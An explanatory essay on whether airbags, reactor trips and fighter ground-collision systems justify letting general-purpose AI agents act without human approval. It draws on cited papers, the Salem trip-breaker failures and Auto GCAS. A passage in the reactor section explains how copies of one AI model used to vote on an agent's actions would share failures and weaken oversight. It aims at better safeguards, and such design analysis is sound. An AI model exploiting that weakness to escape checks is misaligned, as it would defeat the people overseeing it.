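# Whether fast protective automation justifies autonomy for general-purpose AI agents

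## The argument from accepted automation and the reply to it

Many machines that protect people act without a person approving each action, because the harm would occur before anyone could respond. This can be called *reflex automation*. An airbag inflates a small fraction of a second after a crash begins, a nuclear reactor shuts down when certain instrument readings pass a limit, and many newer cars brake by themselves when the driver does not.

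General-purpose AI agents are a much newer form of automation than airbags. A *general-purpose agent* takes a goal from a user and chooses its own steps and tools across many kinds of task. To arrange a conference, for example, it may search the web, write to hotels, run a small program to compare prices and pay a deposit. Its developers can make it stop for approval before every step, only before the payment, or never. People disagree about how often it should stop. One argument for never requiring approval is that society already lets machines such as airbags act alone where people are too slow, and people are too slow to keep up with AI agents.

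The argument is hard to judge without a few terms from safety engineering. The *trigger* is the measured condition, which designers fix in advance, that makes a protective device act; for an airbag, it is roughly a deceleration steep enough to mean a crash. A *demand* is an occasion on which the device should act, and the *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it does nothing. A *spurious activation* occurs when the device acts without a hazard. *Authority* is how much a machine can do when it acts, how often it can act, and for how long.

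### The premises and the people who hold them

No one seems to have published the whole argument as it applies to general-purpose agents. The version below is reconstructed from claims that different people have made, mostly about other machines.

1. Society lets some machines act without human approval.
2. It does so because people are too slow.
3. AI agents also work faster than people.
4. So AI agents may act without human approval.

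Béla Lipták, a consultant on industrial safety controls, holds strong forms of the first two premises. In *ISA book says automation can prevent nuclear power plant disasters* (2013), a notice from the engineering society that published his book, he compares reactor safety systems to airbags and says that "their actuation must not be left up to human judgment." He wants reactors to shut down automatically whatever the operators or managers do, with nobody able to switch that function off. He also claims that automatic systems would have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but he makes this claim in a promotional text, and the premises don't depend on it.

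Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to the same two premises in a webinar that the Brookings Institution published as *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024). Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at Brookings, described two extreme cases to him and one in between. O'Hanlon thought AI should never make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but that it would have to decide when a swarm of defensive drones over Seoul should fire at North Korean rockets and shells, because humans "can't do it fast enough." The case in between was a hundred piloted aircraft flying south. Altman agreed with O'Hanlon about both extremes. In the tidied version of his remark that Axios published in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, he said he had never heard anyone object to using AI against "inbound missiles where you have to act really quickly." About the aircraft, he only asked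 how sure one must be, how many lives the action would take, and where to draw the line. He added that he hoped this would never be OpenAI's decision.

Altman's remark gives the argument limited support. He said that he knew of no dissent, but he also said several times in the same conversation that defence was outside his expertise. He was talking about interceptors, and nothing in the exchange concerns an agent that books hotels or writes software.

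The third premise has its own supporters. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, attribute to Johnsen (2025) the view, which they reject, that people are a potential bottleneck and that taking them out of the loop would speed up society's progress. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, note that vendors commonly sell agents on the promise of getting more done more quickly. As for the conclusion, Adewumi and colleagues name Liu and colleagues (2023) as advocates of fully autonomous AI and Riesen (2022) as a defender of fully autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war. They describe Liu and colleagues as building on existing machine-learning methods and Riesen as making a moral case about weapons, and they describe neither as arguing from protective automation such as the airbag.

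### How far a precedent reaches

The step from the first three lines to the fourth treats accepted devices as a precedent. A precedent extends to a new case only if the reasons for the old decision also apply to it. For example, most countries let an ambulance pass a red light because someone might die in the delay, and because the ambulance has a siren and a driver trained for the manoeuvre. A courier may also be in a hurry, but cannot cite the ambulance as a precedent, because hurry alone was not the reason for the exemption.

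Premise 2 justifies automation on the ground that a person is too slow, but leaves out what the person is too slow to do. With the airbag, a person is too slow to prevent the injury. With the agent in premise 3, a person is only slower than the agent, and may still be fast enough to prevent harm. Suppose an agent writes a report in ten minutes and a manager needs a day to check it. The manager is far slower than the agent, but she is too slow only if something bad happens during that day.

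A defender of the argument can repair it by limiting the conclusion to tasks in which harm really would happen faster than a person could respond. This version is much stronger, though it covers a much smaller part of what agents do. The defender can instead argue that waiting costs money, perhaps citing trading algorithms, which place orders without a person approving each one. Axios mentions another reason, that people are not always the better decision-makers. Either may be a good reason to let an agent run, but the case then depends on evidence about costs or accuracy rather than on the comparison with airbags.

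The usual reply is that speed alone has never been enough to justify automation, even where speed is needed. The automatic devices that society accepts are also narrow, specified in advance, verified, and built mostly to stop things.

Narrowness applies to both a system's *operating domain*, the range of situations for which it was designed and tested, and its authority. An airbag has one job in one kind of event. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user, from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intended action, which depends heavily on the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day with nobody watching, has high autonomy and low agency. Reflex devices also have high autonomy and low agency, if any. A general-purpose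 agent that runs without approval would be high on both, so the airbag is not a precedent for it. The essay also treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. On that view, greater speed or skill does not oblige anyone to remove the approval step.

Specification in advance means that somebody wrote down the trigger and the response before the event. Lipták, for example, proposes a system that vents a reactor's containment through a filter if detectors find hydrogen or high-pressure steam beyond a safe limit, and he wants standards that describe such designs in detail. He is the engineer who most firmly takes the decision away from operators, but he gives it to a rule that other engineers can read. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents in nearly opposite terms, as systems that analyse novel situations and take actions nobody defined beforehand.

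Verification usually ends in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Making that case for an airbag is laborious, but engineers can describe the airbag's use in one sentence and stage crashes in a laboratory as often as they like. It is much less clear what the stated use of a general-purpose agent would be.

The last part of the reply is that protective devices mostly move a system toward a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can remain with the hazard absent or contained. A train standing at a signal is normally in a safe state. Sending a message, deleting a file or paying a deposit does not move anything toward a safe state, and some of these actions are irreversible. This is the weakest of the four parts if read as a rule, because stopping can also cause harm. For example, a lorry may hit a car that brakes for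 no reason on a motorway.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps specify where in an action human approval belongs. It divides what a system does into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to fully. An airbag fully automates all four and has only one action to select. An agent that researches, compares and drafts an order, then waits for a click, is highly automated in the first three and leaves the last to a person. "Autonomous or supervised" is therefore a poor way to put the choice, because the right level of automation can differ for each function. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and then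 by criteria that include its reliability and how serious the consequences could be. They warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can give people new coordination tasks.

A critic of the analogy who lists four differences has to show that people accepted protective machines because of those features. Airbags contain fabric, but nobody thinks people accepted them because of the fabric. The critic can test each feature by looking at cases in which a protective machine kept its speed but lost that feature. If people went on trusting the machine, the feature was incidental to its acceptance.

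A *guard* is a simpler function, which engineers check separately, that blocks or replaces the actions of a more complex system. A guard that halts an AI agent within milliseconds of a forbidden action would be narrow, specified, testable and designed to stop the agent. The airbag is a fairly good precedent for such a guard, and it supports fast automatic intervention on agents more directly than it supports letting agents themselves act quickly without supervision.

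### When a machine should take over from a person

The best formal case for premise 2 comes from road safety. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, challenge the "human-centered automation" principle that the human must have final authority over the machine. They observe that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A strict reading would forbid automatic emergency braking, because the machine analyses the situation, picks the action and performs it. They use elementary probability to show how the strict reading would reduce safety.

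In their first case the car ahead brakes hard and the driver, perhaps distracted, does nothing. A computer monitors the traffic. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and if it finds no braking it gives support. The support is either a warning or automatic braking. Both classifications can be wrong. In slightly simplified notation, let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, *n* the chance that it correctly registers a driver who is doing nothing, *k* the chance that it overlooks a driver who is already braking, *f* the chance that it calls a safe situation unsafe, and *r* the chance that a driver responds to a warning by acting. If the classification errors are independent, and the warning and the brakes themselves work, the probabilities are these:

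| True situation | With a warning | With automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver passive: accident averted | d × n × r | d × n |
| Unsafe, driver already braking: needless support | d × k | d × k |
| Safe, driver not braking: wrong support | f × n | f × n |

Automatic braking does better than a warning in the first row whenever *r* is below 1, and it is below 1 because drivers sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to understand them. With invented values of 0.95 for *d*, 0.99 for *n* and 0.7 for *r*, the warning averts about 66 percent of the accidents and the automatic brake about 94 percent. The other two rows are the same in both columns, because giving the machine the power to act does not make its mistakes more frequent.

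False alarms do more harm when the computer brakes than when it only warns. A false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while false braking may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this, but their model leaves out the harm that errors cause. They also point out that a computer can reduce false alarms by waiting as long as possible to collect more data, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't need the driver to react. So when time is short, the need to avoid false alarms is a reason to favour automatic action.

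In their second case, a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver can still push through ("soft protection"), or ignore the driver's steering for a while ("hard protection"). By the same calculation, hard protection prevents the most accidents. Yet in driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki had run with two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so errors can't explain the resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that forbids what they want to do. If so, this complicates the idea that society likes machines that stop things, because here the machine was stopping the drivers themselves.

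Adding costs gives a rough test for when a machine should act at once. The test is a simplification made for the present question; Inagaki and Sheridan do not propose it. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, given that the trigger has fired. *H* is the harm if nobody averts it, *m* and *h* are the chances that the machine and the human would avert it in time, and *C* is the cost of a spurious activation. If the machine acts, the expected loss is p × H × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × C. If it waits for a person, and that person never acts on a false alarm, the expected loss is p × H × (1 − h). Acting at once is better when

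p × H × (m − h) > (1 − p) × C.

If p = 0.9, H = 100, m = 0.95, h = 0.05 and C = 1, the left side, the gain from speed, is 81 and the right side is 0.1, so the machine should act without asking for permission. When the task can wait, the person averts the harm as reliably as the machine, and h rises to 0.95. The gain is then zero and the right side is still 0.1, so waiting is better. The machine is as fast as before, but its speed affects the test only through the difference between *m* and *h*, so premise 3 gives the argument little support on its own.

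The value of *C* matters as much. In the first example, acting stops being worthwhile once the harm from a spurious activation exceeds 810, about eight times the harm it was meant to prevent. Designers can keep *C* low by limiting a device's authority. It is hard to set an upper limit on *C* for a general-purpose agent with a payment card, a mail account and the ability to run programs, and no one can apply the test without that limit. O'Hanlon's scale looks sensible because an interceptor fired on a false alarm is merely wasted, whereas a nuclear launch on a false alarm starts a war. Altman was asking for *p* and *C* when he asked how sure one must be and how many lives would be lost by acting.

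The value *p* also differs from the sensor's accuracy. We can keep the invented braking figures and add a false-alarm chance *f* of one in a thousand. If only one check in ten thousand meets a real emergency with a passive driver, and every other check finds a safe road and a driver who isn't braking, then only about 9 percent of activations are genuine. With the other values from the first example, acting is still worthwhile as long as the harm from a false activation is less than about 8.5. A brief action that does little harm when mistaken can therefore be worth taking even if it is usually mistaken, but a more harmful one can't, however competent the machine is in general.

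### Two papers against full autonomy

Mitchell et al. and Adewumi et al. both oppose fully autonomous AI, but they mean different things by the phrase, so citing them together as the opposition to premise 4 would be misleading.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. This is the highest level on their five-level scale. At the first level, a model only processes text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between branches of a program; at the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs; and at the fourth, it controls a loop of several steps and decides whether to continue. Developers control which code the system can reach at the first four levels. At the fifth, they lose that control and, with it, the built-in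 means of containing a breach. Overall, Mitchell and colleagues find that risk to people grows with the control a user gives up, partly because steps that each look safe can combine into something harmful. They favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

One weakness of the definition is that the scale's short description would count any coding assistant that runs the programs it writes as fully autonomous. The fuller wording exempts an assistant that stays within predefined constraints. A sealed test environment might provide those constraints, depending largely on how well it is sealed.

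Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss reflex automation, and their definition of an agent excludes an airbag controller, which writes no code and makes no plans. Their historical example is a false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and only people comparing one warning system with another discovered the error. (They date this to 1980, but the news report they cite is about the scare of 1979.) It is a strong example against automatic retaliation, where people had time to check and the harm from a spurious activation had no sensible limit, but it proves little against a machine that acts because nobody has time to check.

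Adewumi and colleagues, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, define fully autonomous AI as a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Developing its own objectives is the third of three levels of autonomy they borrow from Zeigler (1990). At the first level, a system achieves objectives that others set, and at the second, it adapts to changes in its environment. They mention a thermostat as the standard example of a "simple reflex agent", which follows fixed condition-action rules, but draw no conclusions from it about protective devices. They also cite, only as background, a distinction by Shrestha (2021) between automated AI, which is a product of design or coding, and autonomous AI, which decides for itself and learns from its surroundings. An opponent of premise 4 could use this distinction to argue that the airbag is automated and the agent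 is autonomous.

They answer the bottleneck argument by saying that removing people would make them redundant, deprive them of a sense of value and take away human autonomy. Those harms may be serious, but the answer doesn't address the claim that people are slow, and it gives no guidance for an emergency in which a person would die in the time it takes to consult them. They also don't prescribe one form of oversight for every use. They leave developers and other stakeholders to choose it case by case, which would presumably allow automatic braking.

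The difference in definitions matters most for an ordinary general-purpose agent. Suppose an agent pursues a goal set by its user, adapts when something goes wrong, and writes and runs whatever programs it needs on an open network, with nobody approving any step. Mitchell and colleagues would call it fully autonomous and say nobody should build it. Adewumi and colleagues would place it only at the second level, because the user set its goal. They would still want a human to oversee it, but it falls outside the ban in their title.

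## Reactor trips: a fixed trigger and one action

A reactor trip, also called a scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. When the current to the magnets stops, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction within a few seconds. Nobody has to approve the trip, although it takes a whole power station off the grid.

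### From the instruments to the rods

The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training chapter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the equipment at plants such as Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Four separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure the same quantities. Each channel compares its readings with *set points*, the limits that engineers chose in advance. The chapter lists ten triggers, including these:

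| Measured quantity | Trip set point | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | At most 106.5% of full power | Damage to the fuel's metal casing |
| Coolant flow | 95% | Overheated fuel |
| Water level in a steam generator | 37% | Loss of the means to carry heat away |
| Coolant pressure | 2,400 pounds per square inch | A burst coolant system |

Most of these limits are fixed, but the one for reactor power moves. When power falls, the limit automatically drops with it and stays about ten percentage points above it. As it rises, an alarm sounds shortly before power reaches the limit, and only an operator can raise the limit another step, by pressing buttons.

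A trip requires two of the four channels to reach the set point for the same quantity. In the chapter's example, steam leaks slowly inside the containment building. One channel registers high pressure in the building, and then a different channel registers low pressure in the steam generator. An engineer would probably recognise two signs of one leak, but the reactor keeps running because the logic only counts matching readings. The reactor trips when another channel also registers low pressure in the steam generator. The system can do this without diagnosing the leak because its response to every trigger is the same.

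That response cuts power to the rod magnets. While readings are normal, current holds a chain of relays in place. When two channels reach a set point, the relays drop out and open the trip breakers, which are large switches in the magnets' power supply. The breakers also open if the whole protection system loses power, so a blackout causes a trip.

Technicians can test the chain from instruments to breakers while the reactor runs. They use a key that takes one channel's trip function out of service, and the plant keeps at most one such key for each function. Lipták, the consultant who wants a shutdown function that nobody can switch off, would presumably object even to this.

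The trip ends fission, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. Decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour and half a percent after a day. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped automatically when the earthquake struck, and three cores melted after the tsunami disabled their cooling. So a tripped reactor is safe only while pumps or natural circulation carry the heat away.

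### Which actions must be automatic

American design criteria require the protection system to start automatically during disturbances that engineers expect in a plant's lifetime, such as the loss of outside power, and to do so before the fuel exceeds its design limits. In British and German practice, the response to a fault should be automatic if it is needed within about thirty minutes, and operators can take over after that.

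*Adaptive Automation*, a study for the NRC by O'Hara and Higgins (2020), describes an international standard for dividing nuclear work between people and machines. The standard requires designers to set criteria, which may include how quickly and accurately a function must happen, its complexity, legal requirements and cost. O'Hara and Higgins also say that people should stay involved in functions whose consequences are significant enough to need human judgement. Few functions matter more than the reactor trip, but it looks like an exception because the worst consequences come from failing to act, and a person who has to approve the trip can only delay it.

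Thirty minutes is far longer than an operator needs to turn a switch. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) gives times for Salem, a plant in New Jersey whose automatic trip had just failed twice. In the worst case that NRC staff analysed, the plant loses all its normal feedwater and the reactor doesn't trip. Someone then has about a minute and a half to shut off the turbine to keep the pressure within design limits. Staff walked through the control room and found that an operator could take all the necessary actions in less than half a minute.

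On those figures a person can trip the reactor fast enough, at least in a walk-through, but doing so reliably in a real emergency is difficult. After the failures, Salem retrained its operators and asked them to write down the seven steps for tripping the reactor by hand. NRC staff sampled five of the answers and found errors in four. "Too slow" in premise 2 therefore includes people who might act in time but can't be relied on to do so.

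### Voting, and failures that channels share

Voting between channels reduces two kinds of error at once. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real demand and a 1 in 100 chance of signalling a demand that isn't there. If the channels fail independently, the results are these:

| Arrangement | Fails to trip when needed | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
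| Either of two channels | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two of three channels | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two of four channels | 4 in 1,000,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

With four channels and two votes needed, the system misses a demand only if at least three channels fail. The chance of that is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million. The fourth channel also lets technicians take one out for testing and still have a two-of-three system, according to the NRC chapter.

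The calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of channel failures have a cause that disables all four channels together, such as the same calibration mistake. The probability of losing all four to a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, which is about 125 times the probability of the trip failing through independent faults. Adding more channels doesn't reduce the shared-cause probability.

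Any protection built from copies of one design has this limit. If a developer has four copies of an AI model vote on whether an agent's next action is safe, the copies share their training and probably many of their mistakes, so the fraction of failures they share could be much higher than 5 percent. If they always failed together, four would be no better than one. A check that works on a different principle would add more protection than further copies, even if it were less reliable on its own.

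Reactor designers do use different principles. NRC's *Issue 115* identifies two forms of diversity in the Westinghouse trip system: the sensors measure different quantities, and the breakers have different kinds of opening device. Salem had both kinds of opening device in 1983, but its automatic signal reached only one.

### Salem, February 1983

Salem Unit 1 had two trip breakers in series, so opening either one would have dropped the rods. Each breaker had an undervoltage device, which opened it on losing power, and a shunt device, which opened it on receiving power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices, while the manual switch operated both types of device.

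On 22 February, while the reactor was starting up at 20 percent power, the water level in a steam generator fell to its set point. The protection system sent a correct trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 3 seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis of the two events. As Dircks explains, they did so because of an electrical fault they had already spent 20 to 30 seconds assessing, not because the automatic trip had failed. Their decision happened to come at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, which hid the failure.

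On 25 February, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again, and this time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor. Control room indicators showed that the protection system had signalled a trip, but Dircks found that the operators neither understood nor trusted them. They reassessed the plant from other readings before tripping it, and didn't recognise for about half an hour that the automatic system had failed. The company discovered the earlier failure on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led it to re-examine a computer printout.

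The latches in the undervoltage devices had stuck. NRC staff listed dirt, wear, corrosion and poor lubrication among the likely causes, and found that the company had run no preventive maintenance programme for the breakers since installing them. The fail-safe design protected against a loss of power, so it didn't help when friction held the latches in place.

There had been plenty of warning. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists four other plants where a breaker had stuck in a similar way, and reproduces a 1974 letter in which Westinghouse, the manufacturer, recommended cleaning and light lubrication, at first every six months. At Salem itself, a breaker had failed on Unit 2 in August 1982, and another single failure followed there in January 1983. In all these cases only one breaker stuck, so the other could still trip the reactor. This redundancy kept the plants safe, but it made a common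 defect look like a series of isolated faults.

Testing had not exposed the defect either. The company tested one of Salem's two breakers every month, and both worked in real trips on 20 February, two days before both failed. It also opened the breakers every week with the shunt devices. NRC staff thought wear from frequent use was the most probable cause of the sticking, so some of the testing may have made the breakers worse.

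The NRC risk analysis shows how much the shared defect mattered. It puts the first breaker train's chance of failure at 1.5 in 1,000, and the second's at 19 percent if the first has failed. The chance that both fail is therefore about 280 in a million, compared with about 2 in a million for two independent trains. The invented 5 percent in the voting example was, if anything, optimistic.

### The rules that followed

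The NRC issued its bulletin on the day of the second failure, requiring most plants with the same type of breaker to test the undervoltage devices within 24 hours unless they had done so in the previous five days. Two weeks later, the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 83-04* (1983) reported that General Electric breakers had also failed undervoltage tests. Buying one breaker from each manufacturer would therefore not have guaranteed that the breakers failed independently.

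In July the NRC sent every licensee a list of required actions, set out in its *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*. (An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is an expected disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.) Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt devices as well. All plants had to analyse unplanned shutdowns before restarting, test safety equipment after maintenance, and test the different trip devices independently.

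A broader rule from June 1984 requires pressurised-water plants to have equipment, independent of the trip system, that starts emergency feedwater and shuts off the turbine. Calvert Cliffs also added a second scram system, which cuts the power to the rods at a different point if two of four pressure instruments read above 2,450 pounds per square inch. This is slightly higher than the ordinary trip setting, so the backup acts only if the first system has failed, but both scram systems depend on the same rods being free to fall.

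The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a critical history, calls the rule "too little, too late". The regulator raised concerns about the reliability of these systems in the mid-1960s, then spent the 1970s exchanging studies with an industry that resisted change. By the history's account, other measures had already reduced the hazard by 1984. If that is right, society accepted automatic trips for about two decades while engineers still disputed their reliability, so acceptance alone is weak evidence that a device's autonomy is justified.

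### Reliability and the cost of a needless trip

The reliability figures for trip systems come largely from models, because failures are too rare to count easily. The Salem model's 2.8 in 10,000 applies to the automatic trip alone. The same model assumes that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten, which brings the combined figure down to about 3 in 100,000. A risk study of Calvert Cliffs is more favourable to the machine. It attributes about a third of the estimated frequency of core melt to failures to trip, and estimates that this frequency would be 11,539 times as high if the trip system never worked. Together those figures imply a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 with no help from operators. The NRC chapter says plainly that the study assumed a small failure probability, so this is not an independent measurement. (A later section takes up the reliability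 bands in safety standards.)

The main cost of a needless trip is lost electricity. At an illustrative price of $50 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant loses $1.2 million for each day it stays off. Some backup systems cost more to activate by mistake. When NRC analysts compared remedies for failed trips, they estimated that cleanup and downtime from accidental injections of neutron-absorbing liquid would cost $200,000 to $8 million over a plant's lifetime.

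The rough test for acting at once compares *p* × *H* × (*m* − *h*) with (1 − *p*) × *C*. Take *C* as $1.2 million. Operators fail one time in ten, so *h* is 0.9, and *m* is close to 1. In the Salem model, core damage follows in about 2.3 percent of cases where neither the machine nor the operators trip the reactor. If core damage costs $10 billion, an invented but reasonable figure, *H* is $230 million. The automatic trip is then worthwhile whenever more than about 5 percent of its activations are genuine. It passes the test easily, even though the operators are fairly good, because a mistaken shutdown costs so little compared with *H*.

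### What justifies letting the trip act alone

A trip does little harm, and it is also the right response to every condition on its list, whether the trouble is a leak, a failed pump or a runaway rise in power. Engineers can therefore choose the response years in advance, without knowing which event will occur. The reactor still needs cooling afterwards, but the decision to trip doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. For most of what a general-purpose agent does, however, a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong action.

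Salem is also the kind of test case that a critic of the airbag analogy needs, because its protective system lost one feature and kept the others. The trigger was still precise, the signal fast and the action narrow, but there was no longer any good reason to believe that the breakers would open. The NRC kept the plant shut while the company replaced the undervoltage devices, each of which had to work 25 times in a row at the manufacturer and ten more times after installation. Verification was evidently a condition of accepting the system, though the NRC had enforced it badly before the failures.

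In response, the NRC kept the trip decision automatic and required Salem to tell its operators to trip the reactor whenever the indicators showed an automatic demand, "without delaying to evaluate the overall plant status". Staff accepted that this might cause a few unnecessary shutdowns. The operators remained a backup, but for this decision the regulator wanted them to follow the same written rule as the machine. Developers let an agent choose its own steps largely because they can't write such a rule for its work.

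## Automatic ground collision avoidance: taking the controls from a pilot

Unlike a reactor, an aircraft in flight cannot be shut down to make it safe, so a system that keeps it from hitting the ground has to fly it. The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. When a crash is seconds away, Auto GCAS takes the controls from the pilot, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control. It is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

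### From the terrain map to the controls

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how automatic ground collision avoidance works. The computer uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a stored map of terrain heights. It projects the aircraft's path over the map, builds a profile of the nearby ground and compares the path with the profile. If a collision is imminent, it flies a recovery at the last second and returns control to the pilot once the threat has passed.

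The software projects the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It does nothing while that path clears the ground with some margin, however steep the dive, and acts when further delay would use up the margin.

On a fighter, the system always rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times his normal weight. As the recovery approaches, two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other, so an alert pilot can see it coming.

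### A student pilot over Arizona

In May 2016 a student in an Arizona Air National Guard F-16 turned so hard, at more than 8 g, that blood drained from his brain and he passed out. His aircraft began to fall from about 17,000 feet with its engine at full power. Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot* quotes the trade magazine Aviation Week on what followed:

| Event | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) |
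|---|---|---|
| Instructor radios "2 recover!" | 12,320 | 587 |
| Second call, two seconds later, in a 55-degree dive | 10,800 | 613 |
| Third call and automatic recovery, almost two seconds later | 8,760 | 652 |
| Lowest point | 4,370 | not given |

By the third call the aircraft was losing roughly 1,000 feet a second. The recovery used 4,390 feet, which the aircraft would have lost in just over four seconds at that rate. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that found a pilot is totally incapacitated for 28 seconds after such a blackout. The chance that the human would avert the harm in time, *h* in the rough test for acting at once, was therefore close to zero. The instructor had already called three times, as a warning system would, with no effect.

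The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, said in Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* that he couldn't tell at first whether the automatic system or the student had pulled the jet out of its dive. He found out only when they watched the recording from the student's display.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

Airman Magazine, an Air Force publication, lists three requirements in order of priority:

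1. *Do no harm.* The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or otherwise endanger them.
2. *Do not interfere.* The pilot must remain free to fly low, fight, use weapons and keep close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

Crash prevention ranks last among the system's three requirements because on almost every flight the pilot would have landed safely without it, so harm or interference on ordinary flights could easily outweigh a few rescues. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by a group building open-source versions for other aircraft, points out that pilots turn off any automatic system that keeps interfering. Too many false alarms therefore defeat crash prevention as well as the requirement not to interfere.

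The software does not act when it lacks reliable data. For example, it does not take control if it can't verify the sensors that measure which way up the aircraft is, because a hard pull-up would send an upside-down aircraft toward the ground.

Reactor designers made the opposite choice, so the rods at Calvert Cliffs fall if the protection system loses power. Both choices make sense given *C*, the loss from acting when there is no hazard. A needless trip loses electricity output, whereas a needless 5 g pull based on bad data could kill the pilot. The drawback of the aircraft's design is that a sensor fault can leave the pilot unprotected without changing how the aircraft flies.

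### The 1.5-second limit

Fighters had ground-proximity warnings long before they had Auto GCAS. Niedober and colleagues give three reasons why the warnings weren't enough: pilots turned them off because of frequent false alarms, an incapacitated pilot couldn't respond to them, and even an alert pilot could misread them or fly the escape maneuver badly. False alarms are hard to avoid because, as in a car, a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, often when the pilot was about to pull up anyway.

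Engineers ran flight tests in 1997, with Sweden as a partner, to find out how long Auto GCAS should wait before taking control. Pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated their anxiety to help show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. Earlier work had measured height above the ground instead of time. Using time gave one limit for all aircraft, because an aggressive recovery already reflects what a particular aircraft can do.

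Any error in the map, the aircraft's position or the predicted path is a reason to start the recovery earlier, and the combined margin for these errors has to fit within the 1.5 seconds. In the 2016 dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,500 feet of altitude. If the errors had needed a bigger margin, the engineers would have had to choose between needless recoveries and missed ones.

Altunkaya and Özkol give the idea a mathematical form. Let *a*(*t*) be the aircraft's altitude at time *t*, *g*(*t*) the height of the ground below it, and *b* a chosen buffer. A recovery is free of nuisance if

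minimum over *t* of |a(t) − g(t)| = b,

and if at least one control command stays at its permitted limit until the closest approach. The equals sign makes this strict, because a recovery that clears the ground by more than *b* started too early and counts as a nuisance. Their own design, which they tested only in simulation, met the standard without needless activations and avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives.

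### The accidents behind it and the record since

The Air Force had working versions of Auto GCAS years before it decided to install one. In Airman Magazine's account, accident data helped to stop the programme in the 1990s and later to revive it. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data in 2003 and found that the study he received counted accidents without the hours flown. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. A Pentagon analysis in 2005 and 2006 then found that the rate of these crashes hadn't changed even though numerous warning systems had been added. These findings support premise 2, that people are too slow, much better than a general remark about human reaction times does.

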